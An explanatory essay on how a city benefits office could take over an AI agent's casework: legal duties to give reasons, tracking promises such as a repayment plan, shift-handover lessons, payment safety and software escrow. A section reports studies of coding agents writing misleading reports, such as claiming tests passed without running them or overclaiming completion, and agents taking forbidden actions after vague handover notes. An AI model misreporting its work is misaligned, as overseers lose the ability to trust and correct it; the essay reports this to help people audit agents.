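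The standard test for adequate reasons comes from the House of Lords' *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004). Mrs Porter, a Romany woman, had lived since 1985 in a mobile home on her own land in protected countryside without planning permission. An inspector rejected her appeal in 1998. In 2002 another inspector allowed her to stay because she was seriously ill, had no other site to go to, and was a gipsy in the legal sense. The Court of Appeal wanted "a much fuller analysis", but the Lords found the second inspector's reasons clear and ample.

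Lord Brown summarised the law for such cases. Reasons must enable the reader to understand why the decision-maker reached the result, what he concluded on the "principal important controversial issues", and how he resolved any dispute of law or fact. They can be brief and leave out minor considerations. They should also help an unsuccessful applicant judge whether a different application might succeed, and help opponents see how the decision may affect later cases. A challenge succeeds only if inadequate reasons have substantially prejudiced the person bringing it.

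The case also shows how a past decision can help a later decision-maker. The 2002 inspector compared Mrs Porter's circumstances with those in 1998 and found two major changes: council sites no longer had any spare places, and her health had become much worse. This let him explain why he was departing from the earlier decision. If his only record of 1998 had been the words "appeal dismissed", he would have had much less to compare.

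English courts also restrict the reasons officials can give after a decision. In *ex parte Ermakov* (1996), Westminster council refused to house a homeless family, then defended the refusal with a different reason from the one in its letter. The Court of Appeal held that officials may clarify their stated reasons in evidence but may not replace them.

For decades, written law has required EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based, and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the duty to give reasons in the right to good administration. The EU's courts ask for enough detail for the person affected to understand the measure and for a court to review it, and they normally expect the reasons to be given with the decision. Both provisions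 apply to the EU's own bodies, so a city benefits office would owe its tenants reasons mainly under national law.

### A standard for records of AI decisions

None of these cases was about AI, but together they suggest four requirements for a record of an agent's decision:

| The record must be | Main legal source | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Made at the time | *Chenery*, *Overton Park*, *Regents* | The software saves the reasons with the decision, before the letter goes out |
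| The decision-maker's own grounds | *Chenery*, *Department of Commerce* | The record gives the official's reasons if she decided, or the facts and rule the agent applied if it did |
| Specific to the case | *Porter* | The record names the documents, dates and disputed facts |
| Sufficient for review | *State Farm*, *Porter* | Someone else can follow the steps from the facts to the result |

Suppose the office refuses Ms Novak's claim. An inadequate letter might read:

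> We have refused your claim because it did not meet our evidence requirements. We considered all the information you sent.

The office could send this to any tenant it refused. An adequate letter would be only a little longer:

> We have refused your claim because your proof of income arrived too late. On 4 May we asked for it within 30 days, by 3 June. Your payslip reached us on 12 June. We accept proof up to ten days late if the tenant phones before the deadline. You told us that you phoned on 1 June, but our phone records show no call from your number that week. If you used another phone, tell us the number and we will check. Mr Patel decided this claim on 15 June.

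Ms Novak can now contest the one fact that matters. The letter also records the ten-day tolerance, so a caseworker who reads a few such letters learns a rule that isn't in any manual.

This only helps if the decision depended on the phone call, which the office can test with varied claims while the agent is still running. It should also record what Mr Patel did. If he approved the agent's draft after a few seconds, the letter gives the agent's reasons under his name, and he won't be able to add much when a caseworker asks him about the claim.

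### A secret score in Houston

Between 2011 and 2015, the school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly by a score meant to show how much they had improved their pupils' test results. The software company SAS calculated the scores by a method it kept secret from both the teachers and the district. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers whose scores marked them as ineffective. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued.

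In the part of the United States that includes Texas, a public school that wants to dismiss a teacher has to tell her why in enough detail for her to show any error. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found ample evidence that the school district had not done so. The district gave teachers a list of their pupils and a general description of the method used to score them as teachers, but admitted that they could not reproduce their scores from this. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, despite having far more access to the software. The district did not check the scores. An error of one hundredth of a point could move a teacher into a lower category, and correcting one teacher's data would have meant paying SAS, the software company, to rerun the analysis for the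 whole district, which might have changed everyone else's scores.

The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had explained its general methods, but the samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them tested again. In Houston, the district argued that the teachers had no right to SAS's trade secrets. The judge agreed that SAS could keep them secret, but said the remedy was then to drop the policy of dismissing people based on them.

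This pretrial ruling allowed the claim about fair procedure to continue and rejected the others, including the claim that the scores were an irrational way to judge teachers. The parties settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017), so the case ended without a final judgment. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on such scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the judge's standard.

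The district told the court that it had ended its contract with SAS in 2016. It presumably could not have calculated another score or corrected an old one after that, even with every past rating on file. A benefits office that holds only an agent's decisions would be in much the same position.

### An explanation of the method actually used

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court papers, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked about the assessment, she received information suggesting that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight.

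In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets a person subject to an automated decision demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The firm could not meet this duty by sending CK, the woman it had assessed, a complicated formula or a description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the Vienna court confirms that the real assessment differed from the one CK saw, the firm has to explain how it reached the real one.

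Because of the word "actually", a sensible reason that played no part in an agent's decision does not satisfy the test, so a city can't simply ask a language model to write a justification afterwards. The judgment doesn't specify how to prove that an explanation matches what a language model did, which would be much harder than proving it for a scoring formula.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive far more, including at least the data used, the formula, the value given to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted her to get a list of scores produced by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. With all this, a competent person could probably have kept calculating scores without Dun & Bradstreet. The short explanation that the Court of Justice required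 is better for a customer with a complaint, but it need not contain enough for someone else to calculate scores.

Trade secrets do not automatically override the right. A firm that claims secrecy must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. This procedure helps a tenant but gives the city no right to the provider's method.

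The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An AI agent's recommendation on a benefits claim might also count if officials almost always follow it.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act extends the right to cases in which a person makes the final decision. Under *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, someone can ask for an explanation of a decision that a deployer based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article covers nearly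 all the uses listed in Annex III, including the benefits office's.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act has probably applied since 2 August 2026. The Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) gave that date before the Digital Omnibus changed the timetable, and the amended *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* keeps it as the general rule. For Annex III systems, the amended article delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

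The delayed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A city could argue that until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk and Article 86 covers nothing. A tenant could reply that the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that anyone can read the list. The tenant's argument seems stronger, since the legislators could have delayed Article 86 and did not.

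If she is right, the city has to explain agents' decisions for 16 months before the Act requires those agents to keep logs. The duty falls on the city, not its provider, and nothing in the wording of the right ends the duty when the service ends. A tenant could ask on Monday about a refusal from the previous Thursday, and caseworkers would have to answer from whatever records they had. This gives the city good grounds to insist that the provider deliver reasons with each decision throughout the contract.

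### Whether to extend the duty to AI

The usual argument for a strong duty is that people can't correct errors they can't see. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that obscure systems prevent people from challenging unfair or mistaken decisions and let deployers escape proper scrutiny. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argued more specifically that automated government systems should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, which would be close to what a caseworker needs.

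Coglianese and Lehr, in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), think existing American law requires less, and that agencies can generally satisfy it by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and testing. They also point out that officials' own reasoning is far from transparent. Their approach avoids requiring an explanation of each result, which may be impossible to give. But a city that had a good description of the model's purpose and tests would still not know why Ms Novak was refused.

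Other critics doubt that individual explanations accomplish much. Edwards and Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that rights to an explanation put the burden of supervision on people who mostly lack the time and expertise for it. AlgoSoc published a related argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already contains a similar right.

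For a handover, these objections support saving the reasons for every decision instead of waiting for tenants to ask. Caseworkers can use the record even if no tenant requests it, and an auditor can compare a sample with the agent's behaviour. Checking that the stated reasons are true takes the most work.

### What the duty leaves out in a handover

The law does not guarantee true reasons from people either. An official may refuse a claim on instinct and then look for a rule to support the refusal. A judge who sees only the letter can't tell whether this happened, and the documents seldom expose a false reason as clearly as they did in the census case. The SEC reached the same result twice for different reasons. But an official who has signed a letter can be made to defend it, and colleagues can hold her to the same rule when the next tenant applies.

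Agents make it easier to produce reasons that look adequate. The House of Lords repeated an earlier judge's concern that the duty might come to test officials' "skill in draftsmanship" instead of their reasoning. A language model can write a fluent letter for either outcome, so an office that only reads the letters will learn little about whether they give the real reasons.

A letter written for a tenant can also be unclear to a caseworker. The *Porter* test allows brevity because the parties already know the issues. If the office wrote to Ms Novak, "We do not accept the explanation in your email of 8 June", she would know what it meant, but a caseworker who had never seen the email would not. The office can solve this by linking each reason to the document it relies on.

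These rights leave a larger gap for approvals. The right in Article 86 belongs to people who think a decision has harmed them, and the GDPR right depends on a request. A resident of St Anne's hostel whose claim was approved under the exception for managers' letters has no reason to ask why, but caseworkers need to know why to decide whether to keep paying her. If an office writes full reasons only for refusals, it will know least about the tenants it currently pays.

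Even if the office recorded reasons for every decision, they would not show the current state of its work. A claim waiting for a payslip has no decision to explain. Ms Okafor's file might contain a good explanation of why Mr Patel accepted £30 a month without showing whether she has paid since or who should contact her if she misses a payment. Caseworkers could search the letters for exceptions, as they could with the ten-day tolerance, but they would miss any that had not come up since the office began recording reasons.

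## Handing over commitments in progress

Office records mostly describe what has already happened. A decision letter gives the reasons for a refusal, a bank statement lists payments, and a mail log lists letters. A promise about next month may not appear in any of them until someone keeps or breaks it, so commitments in progress are the easiest kind of operational state to lose.

Promises not to act are especially hard to find. In the invented housing-benefit office, Ms Okafor is repaying £600 at £30 a month, and the office has agreed not to pursue her for the rest in the meantime. Her payments show up on the bank statement. The office keeps its side of the agreement by doing nothing, so its promise produces no letter, payment or tool call.

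### A notation for promises

Researchers who study groups of interacting software agents have a precise way to write such promises down. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, a set of lecture slides, uses the form

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The antecedent is a condition and the consequent is the promised result. Once the condition holds, the debtor owes the creditor the result. "Debtor" here means whoever made the promise, whether or not it involves money. Ms Okafor's plan contains two commitments, one in each direction:

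- C(Ms Okafor, the city, the 10th of the month arrives, she has paid £30)
- C(the city, Ms Okafor, she has paid £30 by the 10th, the city does not pursue the debt before the 10th of the next month)

Both repeat every month until she has repaid the £600. Singh lists seven operations on a commitment:

| Operation | Effect | Example from the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The commitment begins | Mr Patel agrees to the plan on 2 March |
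| Detach | The condition comes true, so the debtor now owes the result outright | Ms Okafor's £30 arrives on 10 September |
| Discharge | The debtor delivers the result | 10 October arrives and the city has not pursued the debt |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | The city tells Ms Okafor that it is ending the plan |
| Release | The creditor gives up the claim | Ms Okafor asks the city to recover the debt from her benefit instead |
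| Delegate | A new debtor takes over | The city passes its promise to an agent, and later to a caseworker |
| Assign | A new creditor takes over | The city transfers the debt to a housing association, which Ms Okafor now pays |

*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* describes a life cycle in which a debtor who cancels a commitment before its condition comes true ends it, but one who cancels afterwards violates it. If the city wants to withdraw from Ms Okafor's plan, it therefore has to know whether she has already paid this month. The life cycle also lets a commitment be pending, which would suit a tenant whose plan the office has paused while she is in hospital.

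### One repayment plan changes hands

Suppose the AI service ends on Friday 2 October. The city's promise to Ms Okafor would pass from agent to caseworker as follows:

1. On 2 March, Mr Patel creates the commitment for the city, which delegates it to an agent.
2. On 10 September, Ms Okafor's seventh payment arrives. The accounts show a completed transaction and a remaining debt of £390. The city now owes her a month without debt recovery, which the accounts don't show.
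3. On 2 October, the agent stops. Singh's rule is that the original debtor remains ultimately responsible after delegating, so the city still has to keep the promise, whether or not anyone there knows about it.
4. On 5 October, the city delegates the commitment to a caseworker, Ms Lund, and records her name beside it.
5. On 10 October, Ms Lund has sent no debt letter, which discharges the commitment. Ms Okafor's eighth payment detaches the next one and leaves £360 to pay.

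If the fourth step fails, Ms Lund may see only a £390 debt and send a letter on Tuesday.

To avoid this, the office needs six items for each commitment: the four parts of the notation, its present state, and the name of whoever is now responsible. Software can search a table of these items for blanks, which it can't do with a summary. The notation works well for repayment plans, which have amounts and dates, but less well for vaguer promises. If an agent told a tenant "we'll see what we can do about your arrears", someone would have to decide what result the city owes her, if any.

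### Who can end a promise

The caseworkers also have to know which promises have ended, and an agent may have recorded this wrongly. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that only the creditor (the person the promise was made to), someone the creditor has named, or someone the organisation's policy authorises can release a promise, regardless of rank. Ms Okafor could let an adviser from a debt charity change her plan, but her neighbour couldn't cancel it by phoning the office.

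In one study, six language models acted as assistants in simulated team chats. In a typical episode, Alice asks the assistant for a room once an agenda is final, the assistant agrees, and someone later cancels the request. Two mistakes were common. The small model Qwen3.5-9B still acted in 69 per cent of runs after Alice herself had cancelled. Larger models kept track of cancellations but accepted them from people without the authority to cancel. When such a colleague cancelled directly, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 per cent of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83 per cent.

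The researchers then gave five of the models a ledger for recording each promise and any change to it. With the ledger, four of them almost never carried out a promise that the right person had cancelled. Llama-3.1-8B still did so in 24 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent without the ledger. When the models had no rule about who could cancel a promise, they recorded cancellations by people without the authority to make them in 42 to 85 per cent of the runs that tested this. A one-paragraph policy reduced the figure to 0 for gpt-6-luna and 1 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B, but Llama-3.1-8B still did it in 68 per cent.

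These were scripted chats about small office tasks, and no one used the ledgers to take over the work. They still show why a list of 900 plans marked "active" or "ended" isn't enough. A caseworker who finds Ms Okafor's plan marked "ended" has no reason to doubt it unless the entry names who ended it. Wei and colleagues recommend recording both the status and who changed it.

### Lessons from shift work

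Industries that run day and night hand over unfinished work several times a day, and some have learned how to do it from disasters. On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. When the day shift ended, the valve was still off and a metal plate covered the opening. That evening a second pump failed. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and tried to start the first pump. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen judged that a leak from the covered opening probably caused the first explosion in the disaster, which killed 167 people.

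Piper Alpha had a permit-to-work system, in which a written permit sets out the maintenance being done on a piece of equipment. *Why are good communications important?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes such a permit as a means of communication between managers, supervisors, operators and those who do the work. The paperwork for the valve did not alert the people about to start the pump, so the pump seemed to them available for use, much as Ms Okafor's £390 debt seems available for collection.

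According to HSE's *Shift handover*, the inquiry found that a failure to pass on information at shift handover was one of many factors in the disaster. The guidance also cites a 1983 incident at the Sellafield nuclear site, where a failure of communication between shifts led to an accidental discharge of highly radioactive liquid into the sea. Wilkinson and Lardner's *Pass It On! Revisiting Shift Handover After Buncefield* uses the explosion at an English oil depot to argue that such failures still contribute to major accidents worldwide.

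HSE says that in an effective handover, outgoing staff prepare, both sides talk and exchange the information the task requires, and incoming staff cross-check that information as they take responsibility. It also tells organisations to identify their higher-risk handovers. ABS, which sets safety standards for ships, summarises a 2006 HSE report that further advises holding handovers face to face, allowing more time for riskier work, and avoiding carrying risky tasks from one shift to the next. ABS adds that carrying them over is often unavoidable. A 20-month repayment plan has to be handed over in progress, but the city could finish its half-made payments before the service ends.

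Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, studied handoffs in practice, using observations and interviews from NASA's Johnson Space Center, Canadian nuclear power plants, an American railway dispatch centre and a Toronto ambulance dispatch centre. They looked for 21 strategies, including a face-to-face update in which the incoming person asks questions, and found 19 of them in at least one setting. The study shows that careful organisations use these strategies, but it did not measure how many accidents each one prevents.

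A handover can also improve the work. Patterson told Ohio State News that an outgoing worker may have become fixated on a single solution, and that a new person can break the fixation. A caseworker might notice that an agent has asked one tenant four times for a document her landlord refuses to provide.

### The I-PASS hospital study

Hospitals provide better evidence that a handover method reduces harm. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, introduced a method called I-PASS for residents, who are doctors in training, at nine hospitals. The programmes were all in paediatrics, in the United States and Canada, and the study ran from 2011 to 2013. Each letter stands for one part of the handover, as MDedge's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors* explains. The same five parts could structure a handover of Ms Okafor's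 plan:

| I-PASS element | What the doctor passes on | What the caseworker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | How urgent the case is: her next payment is due in five days |
| Patient summary | The patient's condition and treatment | She has repaid £210 of £600, and her wages arrive on the 7th |
| Action list | What remains to be done, and by whom | Ms Lund checks for £30 on the 10th |
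| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might happen, and what to do then | If nothing arrives, phone her before sending any letter |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions | Ms Lund explains the plan in her own words, and someone who knows it corrects her |

The last element, often called a read-back, is a quick test of understanding. If Ms Lund says that Ms Okafor is late after the 1st, the read-back exposes the mistake before it does any harm. The fourth element also matters for commitments because the action list doesn't cover what to do if a payment fails to arrive.

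After the hospitals introduced the programme, medical errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm to patients by 30 per cent, according to Critical Care Alert's *Multicenter Quality Improvement Project Resulted in a 23% Reduction in Medical Errors* (2015). *I-PASS Reduces Medical Errors During Patient Handoffs* reports no significant change in the time residents spent with patients and families or at computers.

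The study compared each hospital before and after it adopted the method, without a comparison group of hospitals that had not adopted it. Anything else that improved care over the same period could therefore account for part of the fall in errors, and Starmer and colleagues accordingly write that the programme "was associated with" fewer errors. The programme also included training for residents, observation of their handovers by senior doctors, and a campaign to keep the method in use. The share of residents who had received any handover training rose from 60.3 to 98.9 per cent. A city that copied the five headings into a form would adopt only part of what the study tested, and no one knows how much of the benefit came from the read-back.

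### Half-finished actions in software

Some work is unfinished for only a few seconds. Suppose an agent instructs the bank to pay a tenant £410 on Friday afternoon, and the provider shuts the service down before the agent can save the result. On Monday the claim is still marked "payment due". If a caseworker pays it, the tenant may receive £820 in total, but if she assumes the money already went out, the tenant may receive nothing.

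Software engineers reduce this risk with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the state of the work from which a program can restart. A checkpoint should follow every irreversible step, because a program that restarts from an earlier one will repeat the step. But the program can still stop in the moment between the payment and the checkpoint. A common remedy is to save an entry both before and after:

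1. The agent saves "pay this tenant £410, reference 7719, not yet confirmed".
2. It sends the instruction to the bank with that reference.
3. When the bank confirms the payment, the agent adds the confirmation to the entry.

On Monday, the caseworkers can list all unconfirmed entries and ask the bank about each reference. They don't need to understand anything else the agent was doing.

The second safeguard is to make operations idempotent, which means that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once:

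f(f(x)) = f(x)

"Set Ms Okafor's balance to £390" is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect, whereas repeating "subtract £30 from her balance" takes off another £30. A payment becomes idempotent if the bank records each reference and ignores any later instruction with the same one. The caseworkers need the agent's reference for this to work, because if they send the £410 again under a new one, the bank will treat it as another payment. Phone calls and letters are harder to protect because a tenant can't ignore a second debt letter as easily as a bank can ignore a repeated instruction.

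Work can also wait in a queue of pending actions, such as "on 12 October, send Ms Okafor a reminder if her £30 has not arrived". If the queue stops with the service, no reminder goes out. If it runs on another server that nobody stopped, tenants may get letters that the caseworkers don't know about. The city therefore needs a readable copy of the queue and a way to halt it. Even a complete queue lists only actions the software was going to take, so the office also needs a list of commitments, such as the city's promise not to pursue Ms Okafor.

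These methods mainly help software resume its own work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what an agent should pass on when it asks a person for help: the original task word for word, what it has done and tried, why it stopped, its suggested next steps, and the full saved state. The saved state lets the agent continue after the person gives guidance. If the agent will never resume the work, the saved state is useful only as far as a caseworker can read it, and she has to rely on the other four items.

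### What agents leave out of their reports

An agent that finishes a task usually writes a short report for the person who assigned it. Most research on these reports concerns programming, where the report can be compared with a log of the agent's actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. On average, the final report mentioned 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions. A language model reconstructing the types of action from the report alone scored about 0.20 out of 1.

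A report can reasonably leave things out. A typical session had 59 actions, many of which only opened a file or searched for something, and a caseworker wouldn't want a list of them. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its original plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what the agent had done. In the benefits office, a report might describe the usual repayment terms when the agent had agreed to different ones. However, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared only the order of broad types of action, so the result doesn't show that the details were false.

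Agents can also report work they never did. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Agents can also claim more than their tests establish. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested part of a plug-in with a stand-in for the real program, then assured the user that the plug-in would start normally. It froze on the next attempt. An agent in the benefits office could similarly write "repayment plan agreed" when it had only sent the tenant an offer.

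Reports of completion deserve more suspicion than reports of failure. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of their work and found nine reports that the records did not support, all of which claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 per cent of those incomplete runs produced a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported, 10.3 per cent of which involved an agent that misstated what it had done.

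A caseworker with limited time should therefore review the claims marked "finished" before those marked "in progress". Caseworkers would usually do the opposite, because finished claims look as if they need no attention.

The wording of a restriction matters as well. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* replayed 64 damaged handover notes, in which a ban on some action had usually turned into a mild caution. The agents that received them took the forbidden action in 85.2 per cent of runs. The researchers then restored four facts: that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can authorise it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell to zero. When they left out only the instruction to stop, the figure was 7.0 per cent, but leaving out any one of the other facts made no difference to it. The recipients were agents, so the percentages may not carry over to people, but the four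 facts fit easily into a note for Ms Lund:

> Do not send debt letters to Ms Okafor unless she misses a payment. Only Mr Patel can change this. If her £30 has not arrived by the 10th, phone her first.

### How much a successor gains from notes

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured the effects of poor handovers by interrupting a coding agent partway through 75 repair tasks. Another agent then took over the same files with no further help, the complete log of the first agent's work, a free-form summary, or a note with fixed headings. The headings covered matters such as changed files, test results, remaining doubts and the risk of undoing earlier work.

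When the successor used the same model as the first agent, it needed a median of 99 steps with the files alone, 55 with the structured note, 53 with the summary and 41 with the complete log. The log was about 87,000 characters long, compared with roughly 10,000 for either kind of note. That difference would matter much more to a person than to an agent. The notes helped successors finish sooner, but they improved the share of solved tasks less consistently. In this case, the share rose from 46.4 per cent to about 51 per cent.

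Taking over from files alone was hardest after the first agent had tried something that failed and begun changing its approach. The files showed the latest change but not what had failed. Ms Okafor's file has the same gap if it records the £30 but not that Mr Patel had already turned down £20. If she asks for £20 again, Ms Lund will have to work through the question from the beginning.

### People who take over from agents

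Businesses hand customers from AI agents to people every day. The usual advice, as in *Agentic Metacognition* (2025), is to pass on an easy-to-follow summary of the conversation and everything the agent has tried, so that customers never have to repeat themselves. Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the conversation history, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* notes that these products' documentation describes no test of whether the recipient understands the material.

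The best field evidence comes from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report an experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer service workers. Some supervised an AI agent on routine chats and took over when necessary, while others handled every chat themselves. The researchers compared the chats that changed hands with similar ones that a person had handled from the start:

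| Why a person took over | Chat duration | Customer rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's abilities | 19.1% longer | No significant difference |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 40.8% longer | 0.93 lower |
| The worker chose to step in | 9.5% longer | 0.52 lower |

Workers could resolve a chat after a technical failure, though it took them longer than handling the whole chat themselves. They did much worse with customers who were already frustrated. These customers were 6 percentage points more likely to contact the company again about the same issue, and workers sent them fewer messages and offered them fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to timing, because the software tended to detect frustration late in the chat. Even with the matching, some of these customers might have been dissatisfied with anyone.

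Taobao's workers had advantages that the caseworkers would lack. They took over one short chat at a time, with the customer still present to answer questions, while the agent kept handling other chats. On Monday, the caseworkers take over the whole caseload at once. The experiment suggests that the office should contact tenants before missed payments and wrong letters make them angry.

### When the agent can no longer answer questions

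Shift workers and doctors taking over from a colleague rely on being able to ask questions and have misunderstandings corrected. If the city knows in advance that the service will end, its caseworkers can do the same with the agents while they still run. A caseworker would write each repayment plan in her own words and compare it with the original letter or call record, asking the agent where to find anything that is missing. The agent's confirmation that she has understood correctly would not be enough alone, because agents often claim too much in their reports. At five minutes a plan, all 900 would take 75 hours, or about one working day for ten caseworkers.

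The city can also require explicit acceptance. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, software reassigns tasks only after the recipient has accepted the handover. If the office applied this rule to every plan, it could see on Thursday which plans nobody had accepted and still have a day to deal with them.

After an unplanned shutdown, the provider might be able to restart the model and load its saved memory. The model could then answer questions, but only from its training and the same stored records. It wouldn't remember the phone call with Ms Okafor as Mr Patel does, so its answers would be another summary. Caseworkers could use it to find a document and then read the document themselves.

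The notation for commitments suggests a better person to ask. Every commitment has a creditor, and switching off the agent doesn't affect what the creditor knows. The office could write to each of the 900 tenants:

> Our records show that you pay £30 by the 10th of each month, and that we will not pursue your debt while you do. Please tell us by 30 October if this is wrong.

This is a read-back to the person who received the promise. Some tenants won't reply, and a few may claim better terms than they had. The office can keep to the recorded terms for anyone who doesn't answer, and bank records can settle many disputes about amounts. A tenant whose plan is missing from the list won't get the letter unless the office also writes to everyone else who makes regular payments.

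The office can suspend all debt letters until the replies arrive. The city would collect some money a few weeks late, but a letter to Ms Okafor would break an agreement she had kept for seven months. The questions that caseworkers still can't answer, in a real takeover or a rehearsal, show which fields to add to the commitment list.

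## Escrow, open formats and data portability when a provider fails

Ms Lund can't use a commitment list if it is on a server that the city can no longer reach. This can happen when a provider goes bankrupt, a government orders a model offline, or a supplier ends a contract with a customer it no longer trusts. The city can ask a third party to hold a copy of what it would need, insist on file formats that other software can open, and use its legal rights to get data back. These arrangements were developed for ordinary software, and their usual terms often don't cover the parts of an AI service that caseworkers depend on.

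### How source code escrow works

Source code is the text that programmers write and that other software turns into a working program. Software companies usually keep it secret, so if a company closes, its customers can't repair the program or move it elsewhere. Escrow reduces this risk by placing a copy with a third party. UpCounsel describes three participants: the provider, the customer, and an escrow company that stores the deposit and follows an agreed release procedure. For the housing-benefit office, an escrow would work like this:

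1. **Agreement.** The city, the provider and the escrow company settle what the provider will deposit, which events will release it, and what the city may then do with it. They don't always sign the same contract, so each document has to set out who owes what.
2. **Deposit.** The provider sends a complete copy. Escrow London's *SAAS ESCROW SINGLE BENEFICIARY AGREEMENT TEMPLATE*, a standard contract for software that customers use online, allows 20 business days for this.
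3. **Updates.** The provider sends another copy after each new release of the product. Escode, which sells escrow, also asks for an up-to-date list of the outside components that the program relies on.
4. **Verification.** The escrow company tests the deposit as thoroughly as the parties have agreed.
5. **Release.** If a release event occurs, such as the provider's insolvency, the escrow company sends the materials to the city.
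6. **Permitted use.** The city may use them only for the agreed purposes, normally to keep its own service going.

The update rule suits a program that changes every few months, but not agent memory, which changes whenever a tenant phones. If the provider released its last version on 1 August and the service ended on 2 October, a deposit that followed the rule exactly could lack every repayment plan agreed between those dates.

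The release rule can also fail. Some providers keep one "master" deposit for all their customers, and Morgan Lewis (2014), a law firm, warns that the terms of a master agreement may differ from those in a customer's own contract. Suppose the city's contract requires release if the provider discontinues the service, but the master agreement covers only insolvency. If a profitable provider drops its benefits product, the escrow company has no authority to release anything. VITA, the state of Virginia's information technology agency, therefore tells public bodies to insist on clearly defined release conditions and the power to give the escrow company effective instructions. It also warns that suppliers are likely to resist any escrow clause.

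### Bankruptcy and section 365(n)

When an American company goes bankrupt, the trustee who manages its affairs can reject a contract under which both sides still have duties. In 1985 a US appeals court ruled that a customer lost the right to use a licensed metal-coating process when its bankrupt supplier rejected their contract. Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor’s Bankruptcy* (2009) explains that Congress responded in 1988 by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code, which gives special protection to customers who license intellectual property.

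If the trustee rejects a customer's licence, the customer can either treat the contract as over and claim damages, or keep its rights to the intellectual property and continue paying royalties. Those rights extend to any "embodiment" of the property (Skadden, 2010), which would include a copy of the code. VITA adds that the customer can enforce an escrow agreement that accompanies the licence.

Under this protection, the customer keeps its rights only as they stood immediately before the bankruptcy case began, and gets no rights to anything the company creates later, according to FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use*. The statutory text in Cooley's *Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2008) lets the customer enforce any exclusive rights, but not make the company perform the rest of the contract. The city's benefits office could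 therefore keep a right to the software but not compel anyone to host it, fix it or answer questions about it.

The US Bankruptcy Code's definition of intellectual property covers trade secrets, inventions, patent applications, plant varieties, copyrighted works and chip designs. A provider's model weights would probably qualify as a trade secret. But a city that only subscribes to an online service may have no licence to run the software itself, in which case section 365(n) would preserve few rights for it. Ms Okafor's repayment plan isn't the provider's intellectual property, so the city has to secure it by other means.

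### How often deposits work

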